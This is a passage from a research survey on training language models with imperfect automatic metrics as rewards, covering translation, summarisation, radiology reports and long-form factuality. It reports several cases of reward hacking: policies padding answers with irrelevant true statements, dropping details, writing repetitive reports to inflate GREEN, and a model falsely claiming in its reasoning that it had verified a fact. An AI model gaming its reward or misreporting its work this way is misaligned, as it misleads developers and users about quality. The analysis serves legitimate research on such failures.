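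An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also preferred WALAR's translations, giving them an average score of 67 out of 100, compared with 57 for the original model's. People compared the two models' translations for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42% of cases and judged the two equal in 34%. From English into Kannada, they preferred WALAR's in 51% and judged the two equal in 39%. Training on an imperfect metric therefore improved translation once the researchers had fixed the flaws they knew about. They found most of these flaws by watching the policy exploit them, which suggests that developers using a new metric should expect to do the same.

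### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU as a reward for a general assistant, although after these experiments it looked unlikely to suit open-ended requests with no single correct response. They began with 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU picked the answer people had preferred 74% of the time. Two strong reward models did so about 76% to 78% of the time, and choosing the longer answer matched people's preference 65% of the time.

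They then trained three models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the smaller of the two reward models as the reward. For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the reference answers. An LLM judge scored the models' responses to four sets of requests, and the table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before training | Trained on references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
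| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU worked nearly as well as training on the reward model for the larger Qwen model, slightly better for Llama, and somewhat worse for the smaller Qwen model. BLEU can be up to 48 times faster to compute. On creative writing tasks, where comparison with a single reference might seem most restrictive, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training on BLEU and 67.2 after training on the reward model.

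Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer to be at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Because these figures include ties and the two annotators agreed only moderately, the test rules out a collapse like the one in storytelling but not a modest disadvantage. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest VeriScore, the factuality metric described earlier, on two of three sets of questions, and scored about the same as the model trained with the reward model on the third.

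After training with BLEU as the reward, the larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%. Fewer than 1% of the references begin with that word, so there is no obvious reason it would raise the BLEU score. Models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified slight tendencies that the Qwen models already had, which resembles the peakiness effect in translation.

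Of the conditions that helped BLEU succeed, the most important was probably the quality of the references. When a single strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, BLEU matched human preferences more than 72% of the time. With references from a Qwen model of only half a billion parameters, agreement fell to 61%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. BLEU only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference, so the method depends on a capable writer or model to supply good references.

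The researchers ran each starting model on 50,000 requests, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores. BLEU also worked with randomly chosen requests, but less well. This fits the earlier finding in translation that training on BLEU helps most where a model still has much to learn. BLEU agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where two correct answers can look very different.

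The starting models were also far more capable than those of 2017. Most answers sampled from a capable model are fluent, so the one with the most overlap is likely to be a real answer rather than a string of common words. Llama still needed a round of ordinary training on all 50,000 requests before reinforcement learning, because it could not handle conversational requests reliably.

The training was also short: a single pass through 5,000 requests, or about 1,250 updates. Chang and colleagues did not test longer training. BLEU still gives a false sentence a high score if it differs from the reference by one word, and a longer run would give the policy more opportunity to exploit such errors.

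## Training experiments on the factual consistency of summaries

Several groups have trained summarisation models on metrics designed to detect unsupported claims. In the most informative experiment, people also checked the summaries and found a large improvement. However, they still found unsupported content in more than two fifths of the summaries when the metric passed nearly all of them.

### Rewards based on a reference summary

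In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used an entailment model to score each sentence of the model's summary, and the reward was the average entailment probability. The premise was the human-written reference summary rather than the article, because entailment models at the time worked less well on long texts. They assumed that the article supports the reference, so that anything that follows from the reference also follows from the article. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the average by the summary's length divided by the reference's length.

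On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, training on the entailment reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, compared with 28.2% for training on ROUGE. Another model alternated between the entailment reward and a version of ROUGE from one batch to the next, which avoided having to choose weights for adding the two together. People compared its summaries of 100 articles with those of an earlier model by other researchers, and found the new summary more relevant in 55 cases and the earlier one in 34. "Relevance" covered importance, accuracy and repetition together, so the result does not show whether accuracy improved.

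Gunasekara and colleagues (2021) used question answering instead of entailment. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports that they used questions from the generated summary to check for inconsistencies with the reference, and questions from the reference to check whether the summary covered the important content.

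Both methods depend on accurate references, which are scarce in XSum, a widely used dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles. XSum uses the opening sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the source, and opening sentences often contain facts that the rest does not repeat. If the bridge article had opened with "The city closed the Mill Street bridge on 12 March" and never repeated the date, the date would be in the reference but not in the source. A model trained on many such examples learns to supply dates that are missing from the source, and a reference-based reward penalises a date only if it differs from the one in the reference. Roit and colleagues had people check the references for 100 XSum articles, and the raters found them fully supported only 23.6% of the time.

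### Rewarding entailment by the article

Roit and colleagues therefore based the reward on a comparison of each summary with its article. They computed it with an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier, which had been the best single metric in Honovich and colleagues' tests. The policy was T5, a Google language model of the same size, already trained on XSum's reference summaries.

If $p$ is the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary, the reward is $\log p$. The researchers gave this reward a weight of $1-\alpha$ and the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$. Putting these weights into the formula for the best policy gives

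$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The experiments used a weak penalty, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and an exponent of 9, and a strong one, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and an exponent of 4. Compared with a summary that the classifier fully accepts, one with $p = 0.5$ becomes 512 times less likely under the weak penalty and 16 times less likely under the strong one. A summary with $p = 0.9$ becomes only 2.6 and 1.5 times less likely, respectively. The reward therefore mainly discourages summaries that the classifier doubts, and does nothing to discourage errors that it overlooks. These figures describe the optimal policy, which real training does not reach. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the policy's outputs are, also differed between the two settings. It was 1 with the weak penalty and 0.3 with the strong one.

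For comparison, the researchers used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. They removed every training example whose reference it rejected and trained a model in the ordinary way on the remaining 60%. Keeping that much of the data suggests the classifier was lenient, because the human raters accepted few of the references.

Three people then rated each model's summaries of 100 test articles. They answered yes or no to four questions: whether the summary was understandable, whether the article supported everything in it, whether it captured the main idea, and whether it was concise. They were to answer no if a summary departed even slightly from the desired property. The table gives the percentage of yes answers to three of the questions. Nearly all the summaries were understandable. The metric's pass rate is the share of summaries in the whole test set that the classifier gave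 a probability above one half.

| Summaries | Metric's pass rate | Supported | Main idea | Concise | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 words |
| Ordinary training, filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 words |
| Entailment reward, strong penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 words |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 words |
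| Human references | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | – |

### A real gain and a large gap

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that raters judged supported rose by 29 percentage points, roughly doubling. That rise is too large to be a sampling accident, although the true margins of error are wider than the 5 to 6 points the paper reports. Its calculation treats all 300 ratings as independent, but each summary was rated three times, and all three raters agreed on support only 60% of the time. The Q² metric, which checks consistency by question answering and was not used in training, also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. Training on an imperfect metric therefore made the summaries more accurate, and it was a more effective use of the classifier than filtering the training data.

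The metric greatly overstated how accurate the summaries were. After training, it passed 94.7% of them, while raters judged 56.6% supported. The gap was 37 points before training and 38 afterwards, so the metric's 31-point rise was a fair estimate of the improvement. But a developer who knew only the final pass rate would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The classifier also became less useful as training went on. Before training, it rejected about 36% of summaries, while raters found about 73% unsupported. Even if every rejection was correct, it detected only half of the unsupported summaries. After training with the weak penalty, it rejected about 5% and raters found 43% unsupported, so it detected at most an eighth. Training had removed many of the errors that the classifier could detect, and the classifier missed most of those that remained, so more training on the same reward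 would have corrected little.

The weaker penalty gave better results on every human measure except intelligibility, where the difference was negligible. Across all four trained models, human-judged support rose in the same order as the metric. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves suggest that a weaker penalty might do harm, because true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues, but two penalty settings are too few to show where that decline would begin.

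### Missing details and shorter summaries

A summary with less detail has fewer chances to be wrong. With the weak penalty, the average length fell by about a fifth. Roit and colleagues also tracked individual summaries through the run with the strong penalty and examined 60 cases in which the classification had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had left out a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. For example, a summary that first reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park later mentioned only the arrests. In 13 cases, the policy had replaced a detail with something vaguer. Two astronauts who had "landed in Florida", for instance, later "returned to Earth".

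Other changes affected the main content. The policy changed the claim itself in 16 cases and replaced one person or thing with another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

The raters found the shorter summaries more concise and more likely to capture the main idea. But they did not rate whether a summary had lost a useful secondary detail. Leaving out the reason for an arrest, for example, could only help a summary's ratings for conciseness and support, and would count against it only if a rater considered the reason part of the main idea. Omitting such details may be worthwhile in a one-sentence news summary, but a reader of a medical or legal summary might disagree.

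Roit and colleagues repeated the training with T5 models of 220 million and 770 million parameters. The metric rose at all three sizes, but the smallest model shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references. They suggest that larger models adapt better to a new reward while keeping their other skills, and that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which strengthens the KL penalty against them.

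Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google trained the 770-million-parameter T5 on XSum with smaller entailment models as the reward (*Helping or Herding?*). Its summaries quickly became shorter, and the share containing numbers fell. In Roit's experiment, summaries from a policy of the same size had changed only slightly in length. The weaker reward models may account for the difference, but the two experiments also used different penalties and training settings.

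### Errors that the reward accepted

After training with the weak penalty, a majority of raters still judged 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. Five of these contradicted the article and five contained major inventions. Another 28 contained a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article did not give. The entailment model had accepted most of these 28.

In one example, the article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. O'Malley had been an ambassador, so the addition was close to the truth, but the article did not support it. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on facts from its training rather than on the article. Ramprasad and Wallace later measured the same tendency in an LLM judge.

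The supervised model had learned from XSum's references to add such details, and the reward provided little incentive to omit them. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot correct errors that the reward does not detect.

Roit and colleagues also trained a model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. The supervised model's summaries already passed the entailment test 94.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. People did not rate whether the posts supported these summaries. Given the XSum result, this pass rate is weak evidence that nearly all of them were accurate.

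### Preference pairs from a rule of thumb

One response to unreliable metrics is to train without them. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, warned that relying heavily on imperfect metrics risks overfitting to them. They instead built preference pairs from summaries that the model generated in two ways. *Beam search* keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds, while random sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities. Earlier research had found that beam search produces more faithful summaries on average, so Choi's group always labelled the beam-search summary as better and trained on the pairs with DPO.

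The method raised AlignScore by 0.4 to 4.3 points for all three models tested, on both XSum and TL;DR. On TL;DR, GPT-J's score rose from 89.2 to 91.6, while versions trained on human preferences scored 88.1 and 83.1. Those preferences were based on overall quality, and Choi and colleagues cite research showing that people who judge overall quality often overlook factual errors.

The rule does not depend on what the individual summaries say. It works when the two outputs differ greatly, as they do when one is nearly random. If they are almost the same, the beam-search summary may well be less accurate, in which case the label is wrong.

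### Preference pairs from two weak metrics

Ye and colleagues also had a model generate its own pairs of summaries, but used metrics to choose the better one in each pair. To get summaries that differed only slightly, they paired the best result of beam search with either its second-best result or the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

They labelled the pairs with SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore works like BERTScore but compares whole sentences instead of words. They trained with DPO only on pairs where both metrics agreed. In samples of 1,000 pairs, this filter removed 27% to 37%, depending on the model and dataset.

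The experiments covered four models: BART (an older summarisation model with 406 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion). The table gives each model's AlignScore before training, after training on one metric's labels, and after training on the filtered labels. Each row uses whichever kind of pair gave the higher final score. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's summary to the original model's.

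| Dataset and model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, filtered | Preferred by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| XSum, LLaMA | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| XSum, DeepSeek | 82.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
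| TL;DR, LLaMA | 91.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

BART gained most on XSum, where it had learned from the unreliable references, and it matched much larger models by the end. LLaMA and DeepSeek had no extra training on these datasets and already scored well, so they improved much less. Ye and colleagues think DeepSeek's results were also hurt because the metrics scored only its final summary and did not account for errors in the reasoning before it.

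Training on a single metric lowered the model's AlignScore from its starting value in 13 of 32 experiments, counting both kinds of pair, while training on both metrics never lowered it. Filtered labels from both metrics gave better results than unfiltered ones in 11 of 16 settings, and better results than the better single metric in 15 of 16. Some of these margins are less than a point, and the paper gives one result for each setting, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

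The similarity of the summaries in each pair also mattered. When BART learned from pairs of beam-search and randomly sampled summaries instead, with labels from the same two metrics, it reached only 72.0 on XSum. Choi's rule worked better with these less similar pairs. BART reached 66.4 with them, but its score fell from 61.9 to 36.3 when the other summary came from greedy decoding. The paper's main comparison used only the similar pairs, which put Choi's method at a disadvantage, but the two metrics also did better on the pairs that suited the rule best.

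The LLM judge preferred the original model in seven of the eight comparisons. With 500 articles for each dataset, the results for BART and for GPT-J on TL;DR are close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance, but the other five are not. The judge often gave the original summaries' greater detail as a reason. Ye and colleagues explain that their models drop details to reduce the risk of error, much as Roit's policies did. The judge's preference suggests that raising AlignScore made the summaries worse in some way, but it does not prove that they became less useful, because LLM judges may favour detail more than people do, and Roit's raters had liked the shorter summaries.

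### What agreement between metrics can remove

Ye and colleagues argue that single metrics are unreliable but that a combination can capture more kinds of error. If so, developers could combine several weak metrics instead of relying on a strong one, provided the weak metrics don't all make the same mistakes.

Suppose two metrics label 100 pairs and disagree on 30, close to the rate in the experiments. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 82% of the time. The filter removes the 30 disagreements. The metrics agree on the wrong summary in only about 3 of the remaining 70 pairs, so about 95% of the training data left is correct.

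Now suppose that both metrics give higher scores to wording close to the article's, and that this makes them wrong on the same 20 pairs. They still disagree on 30 pairs, but 20 of the remaining 70 labels (29%) are wrong. The filter removes the same number of pairs in both cases, so the disagreement rate can't be used to determine how accurate the remaining labels are. People would have to check a sample of them.

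Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a related result for rewards that average several reward models. They assume that the models are independent draws from a distribution, such as training runs with different random seeds. As the number of models $n$ grows, the quality of the best policy approaches what training on the distribution's average reward would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The policy approaches the best one possible for the given KL penalty if the average reward is correct, but if all the models share a bias, it converges on the result of optimising that bias.

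Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of a T5 model from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into an entailment model. Averaging their scores did little to improve training on XSum, because all five rewarded short summaries without numbers. The same method worked better on TL;DR with reward models trained on human preferences. When those models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% when a single reward model was used to choose. Reinforcement learning still doubled the length of the summaries, because all five models gave longer ones higher scores.

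Ye's two metrics, SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv, differ from each other more than Eisenstein's five do, since the first measures similarity and the second entailment. This is a good reason to expect fewer shared errors, and Honovich and colleagues had found that averaging metrics of different kinds improved agreement with human labels. But both of Ye's metrics compare single sentences of the summary with single sentences of the article, so neither handles a claim that depends on two sentences of the article, and both are likely to favour summaries that copy from it.

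AlignScore, the main measure of success, may share these faults. It also matches parts of the summary with parts of the article, and Ramprasad and Wallace inflated both AlignScore and SummaC-Conv with the same kinds of empty phrase. FactCC and BARTScore improved too, but both had done poorly in Honovich and colleagues' tests. ChatGPT, a more independent check, classified the errors in the summaries and found many more error-free summaries after training. Nobody rated the summaries by hand. BART's 25-point improvement is so large that much of it is probably real, especially since a similar rise in Roit's metric came with a similar rise in human ratings. A shared bias among the metrics could account for all of LLaMA's gain of 2.6 points and DeepSeek's gain of 0.7 on XSum.

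Ye and colleagues also did not compare their method with using the scores directly as a reward. In early trials they found that this required a large policy and a large metric, and that smaller ones often led to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses abilities it had before. They never saw forgetting with preference pairs. But training may have been stable because the pairs came from the original model's most probable summaries, rather than because the metrics agreed. The policy therefore could not discover unusual text during training that both metrics score too highly. A fair test would train the same model on the same articles with a strong metric, each weak metric and the combination, and have people rate all the results.

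### Rewards for correct findings in radiology reports

Reports on chest X-rays are another test of rewards for accuracy. The model writes a report from an image, and the reward compares this report with a radiologist's report on the same image. The metrics are reference-based, but many compare medical findings instead of words. RadGraph-F1 extracts the findings and the relations between them from both reports and measures the overlap. CheXbert checks 14 standard labels, such as "fracture". GREEN is an LLM judge that counts matching findings and clinically significant errors.

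Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train one model with four different rewards. RadCliQ combines RadGraph-F1, CheXbert and two general text metrics in a formula designed to match radiologists' judgements. BERTScore and GLEU, which measures word overlap, are not specific to medicine.

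| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert | GREEN | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 characters |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 characters |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 characters |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 characters |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 characters |

With RadGraph-F1 as the reward, the model wrote very short reports, and every other measure of quality fell. Its RadGraph-F1 score rose less than with any other reward, although training used a stricter version of the metric than the evaluation did. The combined metric gave the best results on most measures, which supports mixing metrics that have different weaknesses, but rewarding plain word overlap worked almost as well. Radiologists describe findings in a fairly standard vocabulary, so matching the words of their reports may require mentioning most of the same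 findings.

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, found that GREEN can favor long, repetitive radiology reports. They sampled four reports for each image, paired the ones with the highest and lowest scores, and used DPO to train a model called CheXagent on these pairs. The preferred reports were only about 7% longer than the rejected ones, but in the configuration that GREEN ranked best, the trained model's reports grew from an average of 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. They then corrected the GREEN score of any report longer than its reference by dividing it by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. When they used the corrected score to choose the training settings, the average fell to 69 words.

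Training on pairs labelled with BERTScore raised CheXagent's average CheXbert score from 47.9 to 53.7, while training on pairs labelled with GREEN raised it to 51.4. For a newer and stronger model, GREEN's labels worked slightly better. Both models kept their performance on other tasks, such as answering questions about images. One radiologist examined reports for three cases and found that training had corrected some errors. Hein and colleagues say a larger study with radiologists is still needed, and Gundersen's comparison used only automatic metrics.

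Mixing rewards does not always bring a clear benefit. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that adding BLEU to a reward for correct findings lowered clinical accuracy from 0.514 to 0.510. Training on the findings first and adding BLEU in a later phase gave an accuracy of 0.516 and the highest BLEU score. The paper concludes that a mixed reward forces a model to give up accuracy for style, but a difference of 0.004 is too small to establish that without repeated runs.

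A model can also earn a reward for a correct statement that it reached in the wrong way. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a spatial reward checked whether the model had identified the right region of the image, and a factual reward checked its description. Training on the factual reward alone gave worse results than training with neither, probably because the model could earn the reward for a correct description based on the wrong region, and training then strengthened the false association. The spatial reward alone did nearly as well as both together.

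## Training experiments on the factuality of long answers

A chatbot's answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" can contain dozens of factual claims, and the question comes with no document to check them against. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to make such answers more accurate, mostly with reinforcement learning. Their rewards usually raised the share of claims that passed an automatic check. But some rewards led models to pad their answers with true statements that had little to do with the question, and others led them to leave out much of what a user would want to know.

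### Why long answers are harder to reward

Without a source document to check the answer against, the training program has to find evidence, usually by looking up each claim with a search engine, as VeriScore does. An LLM judge could rate the answer from memory, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that even the best models get too many facts wrong for this. The paper, from Meta, first appeared in August 2025.

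Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Recall, the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of those facts. VeriScore estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a constant for each set of questions. Chen and colleagues consider that constant fairly arbitrary and count the supported claims instead, but this count weights central and trivial facts equally.

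Checking is also slow. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by checking all the claims at once on 32 H100 processors. They trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Checking these 16,000 answers one after another would have taken about 22 days at the original speed and less than a day at the new one.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

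Chen and colleagues wanted to train a model that reasons before it answers, because they had found that two released reasoning models made more false claims than similar models without reasoning. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and they trained it on the most precise answer to each. They then applied GRPO with this reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

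Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The original model is also the judge, and it writes its own answer before comparing the two. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with ten correct claims scores 0.91.

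The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o determined the share of wins by comparing each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
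| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the answers became more accurate and contained more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Adding the term for detail improved both factual measures again and lowered the trained model's win rate to 36.9%. The researchers read these answers and found many general statements that were true but not very relevant. In an early experiment, they had asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

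The relevance term largely solved this problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The paper's main model uses only the precision and relevance terms, with the detail term's weight $\lambda$ set to zero.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only about half of the gain in precision. The first stage of ordinary training already raised precision to 55.9%, but it cut the number of supported claims to 17.5 per answer. Following that stage with DPO instead of GRPO gave a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision and contained no information about relevance, so it is fairer to compare this run with the GRPO run that used precision alone as the reward, which had a win rate of 43.5%.

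When asked about Bellevue Hospital, the original model invented a founder and an annual figure for emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's street address. In its reasoning, it wrote of the address, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before", although it could not look anything up. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged such false statements in the reasoning.

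### How the weight on detail changes the ranking

Three hypothetical answers show how the terms interact. The short answer has ten correct claims. The long answer has 50 claims, of which 45 are correct. The padded answer adds twenty true but irrelevant statements to the short one. The first comparison leaves out the relevance term.

| Answer | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
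| Short: 10 of 10 supported | 0.909 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| Long: 45 of 50 supported | 0.882 | 0.921 | 1.265 |
| Padded: 30 of 30 supported | 0.968 | 1.002 | 1.311 |

The short answer scores higher than the long one at $\lambda = 0.01$ and lower at $\lambda = 0.1$, with the order changing at about 0.019. Whether 35 more facts justify five errors depends on the user, but the choice of $\lambda$ fixes the same trade-off for every question.

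The padded answer scores best at all three settings, even with no reward for detail ($\lambda = 0$). In that case, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the current $F/(T+1)$, which is 91% for the short answer. A general statement about immigration law is more likely to exceed that threshold than a specific fact about a little-known lawyer.

Now suppose the judge prefers the short answer, but not the padded one, to the original model's answer. With $\mu = 0.1$, the short answer gains 0.1. This is enough to beat the padded answer at $\lambda = 0.01$, by 1.033 to 1.002, but not at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it loses by 1.249 to 1.311. The experiment followed the same pattern, with win rates above 50% at the lower weight and below 50% at the higher one.

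### One point for an answer without detected errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a simpler reward that removes the incentive to pad answers, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against passages from web pages that the researchers collected before training. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction between them and 0 otherwise. Because the method does not split the answer into claims, it processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

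Adding a true statement to an answer never increases this reward, and adding a false one can lose the answer its whole reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time, compared with 49% for an answer with 14 claims. The reward therefore favours short answers, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. In one comparison, a model trained with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.001$ learned to write brief, uninformative answers, while $\beta = 0.003$ prevented this.

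The checker's instructions also allow any claim that the web pages do not contradict. If the pages reported that a city had closed a bridge but gave no date, an answer with an invented date would earn full marks.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards. The table shows the share of unsupported claims on two sets of questions and the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge picks the better of two answers to a general request.

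| Reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Training with Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the claims that disappeared were therefore unsupported. About five unsupported claims per biography remained, as might be expected when the reward penalises only contradictions.

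The comparison with VeriScore is less favourable to Binary RAR than it looks. The VeriScore reward was the percentage of correct claims, apparently without Meta's relevance term, and Meta's experiment had shown that precision alone makes answers less helpful. The researchers also stopped training when a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval, so a stable AlpacaEval score is partly a result of that rule.

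Making a reward binary was not enough by itself, since answers still became less helpful when Chen, Asai and colleagues converted VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same Qwen checker also failed, because the policy learned the styles that the checker rated highly. Binary RAR worked better than both, probably because a single detected error removes the whole reward.

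### Consistency with the model's own knowledge

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu did all the searching before training. Their method, KLCF, is meant to make a model state more of the facts it can already produce correctly, and fewer claims beyond them.

The original model writes eight answers to each question. Another model extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a short checklist for the question, averaging about 11 facts. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a reward model that predicts whether a claim is true without looking anything up. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the version for their 14-billion-parameter model was right 83% of the time.

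During training, a quarter of the factual reward is the share of all checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Another quarter is the share it states correctly among only the checklist facts it addresses. The remaining half is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims. For example, if an answer gets six of 11 checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits four, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.9, its factual reward is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{6}{11} + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac67 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9$, or 0.80. Smaller terms reward readability and penalise excessive length.

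Computing these rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The preparation took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse its results.

The next table shows what each part of the reward contributed for Qwen2.5-14B. The first results column is the share of supported claims in biographies. Recall comes from a different test, and the wins are against the original model on two other sets of questions.

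| Reward | Supported claims | Recall | Wins, LongFact | Wins, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Both (KLCF) | 61.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

As in Meta's experiment, rewarding accuracy alone made the answers much more accurate, but they lost most of the comparisons. This model left facts out, whereas Meta's padded its answers. The checklist prevented the omissions by rewarding particular facts, but on its own it did little for accuracy.

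The very high win rates need some caution, because the judge seems to have responded mainly to the greater amount of information. Qwen2.5-14B had received no training as an assistant, and its responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during the run. The judge was told to consider comprehensiveness, with no correction for length. KLCF also won 97.6% of comparisons against an assistant version of the model, even though it raised that version's share of supported claims only from 61.1% to 65.0%.

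In another experiment, a cruder reward provided much of the benefit of KLCF. When training started from a version of the model that already wrote out its reasoning, the model trained on FActScore alone won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised this to 70.3%, and KLCF reached 79.3%.

KLCF cannot teach a model new facts, and Li and colleagues at Baidu acknowledge that it could reinforce the original model's mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia check to limit this.

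### Labelling the reasoning before answering

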